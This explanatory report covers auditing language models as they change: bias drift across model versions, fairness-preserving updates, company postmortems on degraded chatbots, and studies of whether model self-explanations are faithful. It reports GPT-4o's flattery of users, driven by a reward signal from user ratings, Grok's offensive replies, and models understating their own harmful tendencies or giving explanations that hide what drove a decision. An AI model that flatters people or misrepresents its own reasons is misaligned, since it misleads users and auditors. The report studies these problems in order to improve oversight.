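The experiment mainly measured how much more money a model gave to founders from elite universities. Facchini doesn't claim that this advantage is unfair, since an investor may learn something useful from a degree, and education is not a protected category. The advantage suited the experiment because it was large and appeared in every model, which would make a change easier to see.

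To compare models that invest very different sums, the paper uses *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely the amounts vary). A founder who gets no investment counts as zero. In the first round, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average, with a standard deviation of about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47.

Facchini tested each result in two ways because the 5,400 answers concern only 36 names and so are not independent evidence. A difference between French and White American founders could come from the six names chosen for each group. The test at the level of calls shows whether the model treats these particular names differently, while the stricter test at the level of names shows whether the result would probably hold for other names. Both tests correct for the number of comparisons, since one of nine effects may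 well seem to change by chance.

### The model that kept its name

By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired their first-round models, and the company that hosted DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only gpt-4.1 was still available, under a dated name that is supposed to identify a fixed version. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years, so their wording can't explain any difference in the answers.

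| Effect on gpt-4.1's investment (Cohen's d) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of elite universities shrank by about a fifth. The advantage of French names, which an auditor would have reported in 2025, disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years, even in the test at the level of names (p = 0.005). But no single effect changed significantly in that test after the correction, so the evidence that something changed is much stronger than the evidence for any particular change.

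The elite advantage shrank almost entirely because Harvard's lead over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629. Oxford's lead over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin each changed by less than €500. Facchini had not planned this comparison, so the result is exploratory, and it doesn't explain why the model now favours Harvard less. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or put a different model behind the same name, and the answers alone can't show which.

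There is also some doubt about whether gpt-4.1 gave the first set of answers, in 2025, because the only evidence is the code that requested that model. Facchini's program did not record which model answered each call, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far.

### Successors with the same preference

An organisation whose model disappears will usually switch to the provider's next one. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its successor.

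| Provider | Elite advantage, original | Elite advantage, successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 (d = 0.37) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

Every successor favoured elite founders. In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed significantly between the original and the successor. For the elite advantage alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all the comparisons. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day, but tested the successors in the other three pairs a year after the originals, so part of the difference in those pairs may come from changes in how the companies ran the models.

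Depending on the measure, an auditor could accurately report that the advantage shrank or that it grew. Mistral's successor model gave elite founders a smaller lead in euros, but the standardized difference (*d*) more than doubled because the standard deviation of the model's amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000.

With DeepSeek, the advantage also shifted toward how often elite founders got any money. The original model gave funded elite founders €30,435 more than other funded founders, and its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap in how often the two groups got any money grew from about 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who had decided in 2025 to track only the amounts given to funded founders would have thought the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

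New York's impact ratio would have revealed this change. Facchini's figures imply that DeepSeek's original model funded 62.3 per cent of elite founders and 55.5 per cent of the others, a ratio of 0.89. Its successor funded 90.7 and 57.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.63, well below the federal threshold of 0.8. But the impact ratio compares only selection rates, so it would not have shown the advantage in gpt-4.1, which funded every founder and varied only the amount.

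### How much a model varies by itself

The October round repeated the September test on five models whose names had not changed. Three showed no significant change. The elite advantage for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, which was significant even at the level of names. The advantage for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but this was significant only at the level of calls. It had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so the model's behaviour may be unstable.

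This makes the result for gpt-4.1 harder to interpret. Its elite advantage fell by 0.10 in a year, a smaller change than Claude's increase over five weeks. The best evidence that the fall was not ordinary fluctuation is that gpt-4.1 gave almost the same result in October as in September. But Facchini retested each model only once, which is not enough to establish how much a model normally varies. An auditor would need several runs, spread over days or weeks, before relying on a single figure to describe the model, even at the time of the audit.

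### Six kinds of start-up

The advantage might have depended on the language-learning company, so in October Facchini had six models assess five more start-ups. These worked in delivery routing, bookkeeping, energy saving in buildings, physiotherapy and second-hand children's clothes. Including the original start-up, this made 36 combinations of model and company.

Elite founders had an advantage in 35 of the 36 cases, and it was statistically clear in 33. The other three cases all came from gpt-5.6-sol, which gave elite founders practically no advantage for the energy company (−0.01). The advantage varied much more in size than in direction. The largest advantage Claude gave was 1.6 times its smallest, and Mistral's largest was 2.7 times its smallest. Industry may not explain all of these differences, because every model assessed the companies in the same order and some models may have changed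 during the run.

This was the only part of the research for which Facchini fixed a plan before collecting the data. The final analysis departed from the plan in three ways, but the planned analysis gives nearly the same result. The theory fits the data from the first two rounds, but those rounds are not an independent test of it, because the hypotheses about changes over time took their present form only afterwards.

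If industry affects the size of a bias this much, an audit of a hiring tool for one job may be a poor guide to the tool's effect in another. Yet New York's law allows auditors to pool data from different jobs.

### Why the evidence expires

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a provider can make an audit out of date. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it delivers the model, for instance by altering the safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and unchanged weights. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the switch in its list of changes but doesn't indicate it in the model's response.

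A bias can survive both kinds of drift. If models favour elite universities because providers train them on similar records of what investors have done, replacing one model with another won't remove the preference. Facchini concludes that the bias is common to the whole class of models and persists, but that the audit's figures apply only to the model tested and go out of date when the provider changes it.

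The experiments support this for the elite advantage, which appeared in all ten models from five providers. Female founders also received more in every run of the language-learning test. But the advantage of French names disappeared in gpt-4.1, so not every bias persists. An auditor who has tested only one model can't know which of its biases other models share. One task also can't show whether the theory holds for hiring or lending. Facchini did not check whether people associate the 36 names with the intended origins.

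Knowing that a bias persists is useful, but often its current size matters too. An investment fund could reasonably expect its next model to favour Harvard, and so hide the university from the model. But the fund could not use last year's figures to tell a regulator how large the advantage is now.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid the problem, because it controls the updates and can keep old versions to rerun. An organisation that uses a provider's served model can still store its audit questions and the answers, then put the same questions to the new model. But if the fund had never asked the old model about physiotherapy start-ups, it could not find out later how that model would have assessed them.

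### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes to it. The promised notice periods are in the technical documentation, which the companies can edit at any time.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a standard model | Notice given for the tested model |
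|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (gpt-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (mistral-large-2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Google | None | 3.5 months (gemini-2.0-flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Two cases are too few to show how often providers miss their own deadlines. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms in private contracts.

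These notice periods need to be longer than an audit takes, so that an employer can audit the successor before switching. Six months' notice allows this, but three months may be too short because a comprehensive audit can take several months. The periods don't need to cover the full year for which New York accepts an audit, so Facchini makes the problem look worse than it is by stressing that none of them does. Notice of retirement also doesn't help with version drift. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure can alter a model's output a few times a year, but it gives no dates.

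Facchini proposes that models be audited again whenever they change, rather than on a fixed schedule, and that every response identify the version that produced it. The second proposal would help a rejected candidate more directly, since an employer that kept the responses could tell her whether the same version had assessed both her applications. But the identifier needs to cover filters and settings as well as the model. The version name in Claude's responses was the same in September and October, although Claude's elite advantage had grown.

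### Updates that preserve a fairness measure

Repeating an audit after every update would be expensive. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor could instead work out in advance which updates would leave the result unchanged. They measure fairness by *statistical parity*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

statistical parity = | approval rate of group A − approval rate of group B |

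An update is *property-preserving* if this figure stays the same, within a small tolerance ε. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. A stricter model that approves 30 and 20 per cent preserves the gap of 10 percentage points, but a model that approves 50 and 45 per cent does not, even though many people would consider that model fairer.

Preserving one measure can hide changes in others. In the stricter model, women's impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The formula also ignores the sign of the difference, so a model that approves 40 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women counts as preserving the gap, even though it favours women. The new model may also approve entirely different people, so an applicant whose result has changed learns nothing from the unchanged gap.

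In Ajarra and Basu's method, the owner gives the auditor a sample of cases with the current model's decisions. The auditor doesn't need to know how that model works. The owner then names the kind of model it wants to use next, such as a random forest. The auditor estimates the current model's gap and looks for models of the new kind that reproduce it. The set of all such models is the *prospect class*. A *weak* audit requires the auditor to find only one of them, and a *strong* audit requires all of them.

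An earlier method by Yan and Zhang guarded against manipulation by requiring the new model to give the same answers as the old one on selected test cases. That requirement prevents nearly all real updates, because a model that meets it is almost certainly effectively the same as the old one. Ajarra and Basu's approach allows individual decisions to change as long as the fairness gap stays the same.

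The number of cases the auditor needs depends mainly on the precision required and on how varied the candidate models are. For a weak audit with a finite number *N* of candidates, a sufficient number is, up to a constant factor:

cases = (18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

Here δ is the accepted probability that the error exceeds ε. With 1,000 candidate models, an error of at most 5 percentage points and a 5 per cent risk, the formula gives about 86,000 cases, roughly 16 times as many as Facchini used for one run. A million candidates would require about 136,000. More candidates require more cases because, in a small sample, some models will seem to have the right gap by luck. Halving the permitted error has a larger effect, quadrupling the number for 1,000 candidates to about 345,000.

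Many kinds of model have infinitely many possible versions, so the auditor can't count them. Ajarra and Basu replace the count with the *SP dimension*, which measures how many ways the models can treat the two groups differently. For two men and one woman, a model can approve or refuse them in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps between men's and women's approval rates. Approving only the first man, for example, produces the same gap as approving only the second. The auditor can ignore such differences, which someone trying to reconstruct the model would have to work out.

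The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension, and a weak audit is possible only if that dimension is finite. The SP dimension is never larger than the *VC dimension*, the standard measure of how hard a kind of model is to learn from examples. In that sense auditing is no harder than learning, but it is not much easier, since Ajarra and Basu find that both need about the same number of cases, up to a constant factor.

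The paper tests the method on data about criminal defendants and school pupils, replacing a simple statistical model with neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 cases, the estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the pupils. Elsewhere, the paper reports that errors stayed below its tolerance of 0.5 points, which doesn't match these figures. An error of 2.3 points might be acceptable for detecting a large change in bias, but not for certifying that the gap has barely changed.

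A regulator could use such a method to approve a range of future models in one audit, much as the FDA approves planned changes to medical devices. The approval would hold only while the applicants stayed similar, because the same model can produce a different gap in a different population. The owner would also have to tell the auditor which models it was considering. A company that rents a language model can't do that, because the provider chooses the next model. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work.

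The funding gap between elite and other founders was 6.8 percentage points in DeepSeek's original model and 33.5 in its successor. If DeepSeek had let an auditor test the successor before release, it would have exceeded any reasonable tolerance for a property-preserving update. DeepSeek would then have had to examine the training data and methods to find out why the gap had grown.

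## Company investigations of changed chatbot behaviour, 2025 and 2026

Facchini could show that gpt-4.1 had changed but not why, because an outsider sees only a model's answers. The company that runs a model also has access to its weights, code, and training and server records. OpenAI and Anthropic used this access in 2025 and 2026 to investigate complaints about their own products, and published what they found. Three of these investigations show that a change can be hard to explain even with this access.

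### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told one user that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential", although the user had suggested the business as a joke. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

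OpenAI recognised the problem within two days. On Sunday night it changed the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

Explaining the flattery was harder because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

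Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the honest reply. If the ratings count for 40 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours the flattering reply even though the main signal still scores the honest one higher.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". A direct test would be to retrain the model without the new signal, then without each of the other changes, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show the effect of any single change. The old version was also an imperfect baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the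 last couple of" updates for the flattery, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

The tests before the release had been misleading. In a trial, users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. But if people like flattery, it will raise both their ratings in training and their opinion of the finished model, so the trial was not an independent check on those ratings. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the model even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

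OpenAI gathered stronger evidence about a more trivial change, in which its models mentioned goblins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

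The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, so this figure alone didn't show that training was responsible. OpenAI therefore compared responses to the same training tasks with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style favoured the responses with creatures. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that the behaviour had spread. OpenAI published no such comparison for flattery.

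### Three faults in the servers

Users began complaining about Anthropic's Claude models in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what it found:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts.
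- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, new code for choosing each *token*, the word or word fragment that a model writes next, exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The servers then sometimes dropped the most probable token.

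Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early status report that attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers to a single software rollout. The report was correct about those two models but did not mention the routing error, which had started almost three weeks earlier and affected a different model.

The routing error initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the routine change. The error also affected users unevenly, which averages didn't show. Someone whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got many bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

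The compiler fault had been there for months. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this deeper fault. They removed the workaround the following August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bad answers required both the compiler fault and the removal of the workaround, much as the loan refusal in the earlier example required both a lower score and a higher pass mark.

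A small test program reproduced the fault on Google's TPU chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which settled the matter. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 it had only complaints consistent with the fault, and it never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change for all three models. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on, so rerunning the prompt behind one bad answer might have missed the fault.

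Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. An outside auditor would face the same conflict between finding faults and protecting users' privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is a programming tool in which a Claude model reads and edits a user's files. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The first change had been made about seven weeks earlier.

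| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using the new system prompt |

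A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have avoided the first two problems. A user who kept the default and took long breaks could have experienced both between 26 March and 7 April. None of the three changes was in effect from 11 to 15 April. Together, the complaints looked like a general decline.

The effort setting controls how much reasoning the model writes before it acts. Users had complained that high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users in a message inside the program. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic did not have to search for this cause because it knew what it had changed, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

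The deletion fault was much harder to find. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after a long break by dropping the old reasoning once. If a programmer works with Claude for five turns, goes to lunch and comes back for five more, then on the tenth turn Claude should still have its reasoning from the four turns since lunch. The fault instead made the program delete all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had done the earlier work.

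Two unrelated experiments hid the fault from Anthropic's engineers. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which also suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so testing the public version didn't reveal it. Code reviews and automated tests had missed it too, and the engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic thinks the fault also explains complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly, because each deletion made the servers reprocess text they could otherwise have reused. The explanation is more convincing because it covers these complaints as well as the forgetfulness.

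### Removing one line at a time

The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and normally to 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. During the investigation, its engineers ran a broader set of tests and used *ablation*, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the instruction reduced quality by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it.

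A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose the new instruction lowers a model's true success rate on programming tasks from 80 to 77 per cent. With 500 independent tasks for each version, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 2.6 percentage points. It takes about 1,500 tasks per version to reduce that shift to half the size of the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a test made up of tasks that need little explanation might show no drop, however many tasks it includes.

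Anthropic doesn't name the test, give its size or say how many other tests showed no drop. If it ran dozens, the score on one might well have dropped by chance. The similar result for two models makes this less likely, though not by much if the models tend to fail on the same tasks.

Ablation can also miss a cause. If a prompt has two lines instructing the model to be brief, removing either one may change nothing because the other still works, and the engineer would wrongly rule out both. This problem can arise in practice, since Anthropic says that its instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every combination of 20 lines would take more than a million versions of the prompt, but removing every possible pair would take only 190.

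xAI used the same method in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had posted replies on X for which the company apologised. A code change had accidentally added outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), says that ablations identified three responsible lines, including one that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The code change explains when the behaviour began, while the ablations explain which of the added words mattered.

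Some users doubted that Anthropic had fully reversed its change. One reported that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt and wrote a script to counteract them and several other suspected problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) presents the script's success as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script countered five problems at once, so its success can't show that the brevity instructions were the problem that mattered.

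### What a user's logs revealed

Before Anthropic published its explanation, a user, Stella Laurenzo, had measured a decline. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies Laurenzo as AMD's senior director of AI. The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 actions, such as reading or editing a file. A full text with the same figures is in benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

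| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The analysis connected the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. The hidden share of the reasoning passed 50 per cent on 8 March, the same day users independently reported worse results. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, and that the model still reasoned as before although its reasoning no longer appeared in the files on users' computers. Medium effort had become the default a few days earlier, so the timing in the logs was not enough to separate the effects of the two changes.

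The analysis was nonetheless partly right. It claimed that Claude was reasoning less, and a lower effort setting does reduce reasoning. It also estimated that the typical length of Claude's reasoning had fallen by 67 per cent by late February. The display change can't have distorted that estimate, because all the reasoning was still visible then.

None of Anthropic's three official causes explains a decline in February. Cherny mentioned another possible cause, a default in place since 9 February that let the new Opus 4.6 determine how long to reason. In a later reply, Cherny examined five bad sessions from another user and found that all had run at high effort, yet the turns in which Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning. Cherny said that the company was investigating, but this cause doesn't appear in the April account. Rerunning those turns with a fixed amount of reasoning would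 have tested it.

The user's work had also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Even before the new model arrived, the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 in one week. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect different tasks. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this is weak evidence because the user had written the script in response to the problem. If Anthropic had still offered the old software and model behaviour, the user could have replayed an old task with the old settings to separate the causes.

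### The same weights, different behaviour

Only OpenAI's update to GPT-4o changed a model's weights. In the two Anthropic cases the weights stayed the same, so an auditor comparing the stored models before and after would have found no difference. In one case, the servers had handled Claude's requests or calculations wrongly. In the other, Claude Code had changed Claude's effort setting, its instructions or the text it received.

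Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that answers alone can't always distinguish such a change from a change of weights. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Software outside the model can raise or lower these probabilities before choosing one:

served probability ∝ model's probability × exp(λ × s)

Here *s* is the score that the software gives a token, λ is the strength of the adjustment, and the sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model that assesses loan applications gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2. The software halves the probability of "approve" to 0.4 and triples that of "refuse" to 0.6. A retrained model with no extra software could produce the same probabilities.

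Camargo shows that a suitable adjustment *s* exists for any target probabilities, as long as the target includes no token that has zero probability under the original model. Camargo stresses that the proof shows only what is possible and is not evidence that major companies secretly steer their models this way. The proof also allows *s* to vary over time, so two audits of the same weights can disagree.

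Outsiders can still narrow down the cause if they can compare services that run the same model. Anthropic says that the changes of spring 2026 didn't affect its *API*, the interface through which other programs use Claude directly. An auditor could have run the same tasks through Claude Code and through the API, with fixed instructions and effort. A decline only in Claude Code would have suggested that the cause was the software around the model. In August 2025 the API itself was faulty, but two of the three faults didn't affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, so an auditor could have compared the API with those.

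### Full access without a clear cause

OpenAI's investigation of its programming tool, Codex, was much less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team, describes a week in which a group of engineers proposed possible causes and tested each one. They ruled out recent prompt changes, web search and two stray newline characters. They found no single large cause, but they did find several smaller problems, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a fault that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

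OpenAI's investigators had missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes how a security measure introduced on 1 October 2025 removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI had tested every version of Codex released around that date, but the fault affected only certain set-ups. Fitch traced it to a change in the code and reported it on 8 January 2026. OpenAI fixed it the next day and thanked Fitch in the release notes.

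The fault slowed down the tools that Codex ran but did not alter the model's answers, so it explains only some of the complaints. A team with full access had not found the fault, but Fitch, an outsider with the right computer, could find it because the code and its history were public.

### What an outside auditor would need

The evidence required differs from case to case.

| Change | What an auditor would need |
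|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Both versions, plus models retrained without each ingredient of the update |
| Claude's server faults | A record of which server and software handled each request, and access to the same chips |
| Lower reasoning effort | The effort setting sent with each request |
| Deleted reasoning | Complete requests from before and after a long break |
| Instruction to be brief | Old and new prompts, and enough varied tasks to detect a small drop |

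A user could have collected some of this without Anthropic's help. According to Anthropic, each request from an affected session included an instruction for the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Someone who recorded the program's outgoing requests could probably have seen that instruction repeated, and the user who analysed the logs was already intercepting the replies.

Camargo proposes signed records that identify the weights, settings and code in use on a company's servers at a given time. Such a record would have shown an auditor that Claude's weights had not changed and that other parts had. It wouldn't have explained the deletion fault, because the faulty code was the code that Anthropic had meant to release. The auditor would still have had to read or test the code.

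### How far to trust a company's account

A company's admission of a specific mistake is somewhat credible because it is embarrassing and often partly checkable. Anthropic gave dates and version numbers that users could compare with their own records. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concludes that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models did not cause them. Users' logs support the first conclusion, but the second depends largely on trusting Anthropic's account.

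Companies' early explanations of changed chatbot behaviour deserve less trust than their later ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong, then said it had made changes for users' benefit, and only later acknowledged three mistakes. In its first statement on GPT‑4o's flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention its testers' warnings.

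The fuller account does not resolve a disagreement about those warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged flattery, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem. Only the dated messages could show what the company knew before the release.

Claims about motives are the hardest to check. Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced Claude's reasoning because it was short of computing power. The company said that it never intentionally degrades its models, and that it had lowered the default setting because of long waits and users' usage limits. But it chose a setting it had found slightly less capable in its own tests. This did not change the model itself, so the denial can be literally true without ruling out what users suspected. An auditor could replay old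 sessions to measure how much quality users lost, but would need Anthropic's internal discussion from before 4 March to learn why the company accepted the loss.

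## Whether a language model's explanations follow its changing behaviour

An outsider who can't see a company's code or server records can still ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply is a *self-explanation*, a language model's statement of why it behaves as it does. Self-explanations usually sound convincing, but they are *faithful* only if they name the factors that determined the behaviour. After an update, a model's explanations may also still describe the old version.

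### Testing an explanation by removing a cue

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the line "Hint: A", and the model picks A. A tester asks how its answer would change without the hint, and the model replies that it would pick B. The tester then deletes the hint and reruns the question. The explanation was right if the model now picks B, and wrong if it still picks A, because the hint made no difference. The deleted passage is called the *cue*.

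The test requires no access to the model's weights, but a high score can be misleading. If removing the cue changes a model's answer in only 5 per cent of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95 per cent of the time, even if it cannot tell which answers will change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) therefore subtracts the score that this fixed guess would get. It reports that current models do somewhat better than the fixed guess but make mistakes in simple cases. In one, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. When the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten.

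A tester can also have the model choose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to classify a text, then to change it just enough to reverse their own classification. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told the models to name the key evidence first, the edits became smaller and closer to the reasons that people had marked, but were often less likely to reverse the classification. An auditor who judged those explanations by how sensible they looked would often have preferred the less faithful ones.

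### Do untrained explanations help predict behaviour?

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models without training them to explain themselves. A model first decided a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would decide a similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The similar cases mostly came from real datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features.

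The researchers measured how much of the predictor's possible improvement the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the guesses from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 30 per cent, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model that gave the explanations. It also varied by subject, averaging 43 per cent for diabetes but 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

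Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor looking for discrimination would need to know whether gender affected the choice, but the explanation had not mentioned gender.

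Another model's explanations were about nine tenths as useful as the model's own. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The difference is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

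Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found no such advantage when they asked models about their general tendencies. For example, models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user in each of many school and university subjects. Across nine evaluations, predictions based on a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking for the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. Models also understated their own harmful behaviour relative to their predictions for AI in general.

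The two results are compatible, because the models in Mayne and colleagues' study explained a decision about a particular case, while those in Blandfort and Pawar's study estimated how often they would do something. An auditor will therefore probably learn more by asking a lender's model about one refusal than by asking whether it generally treats applicants fairly.

### Reports that change with the wording

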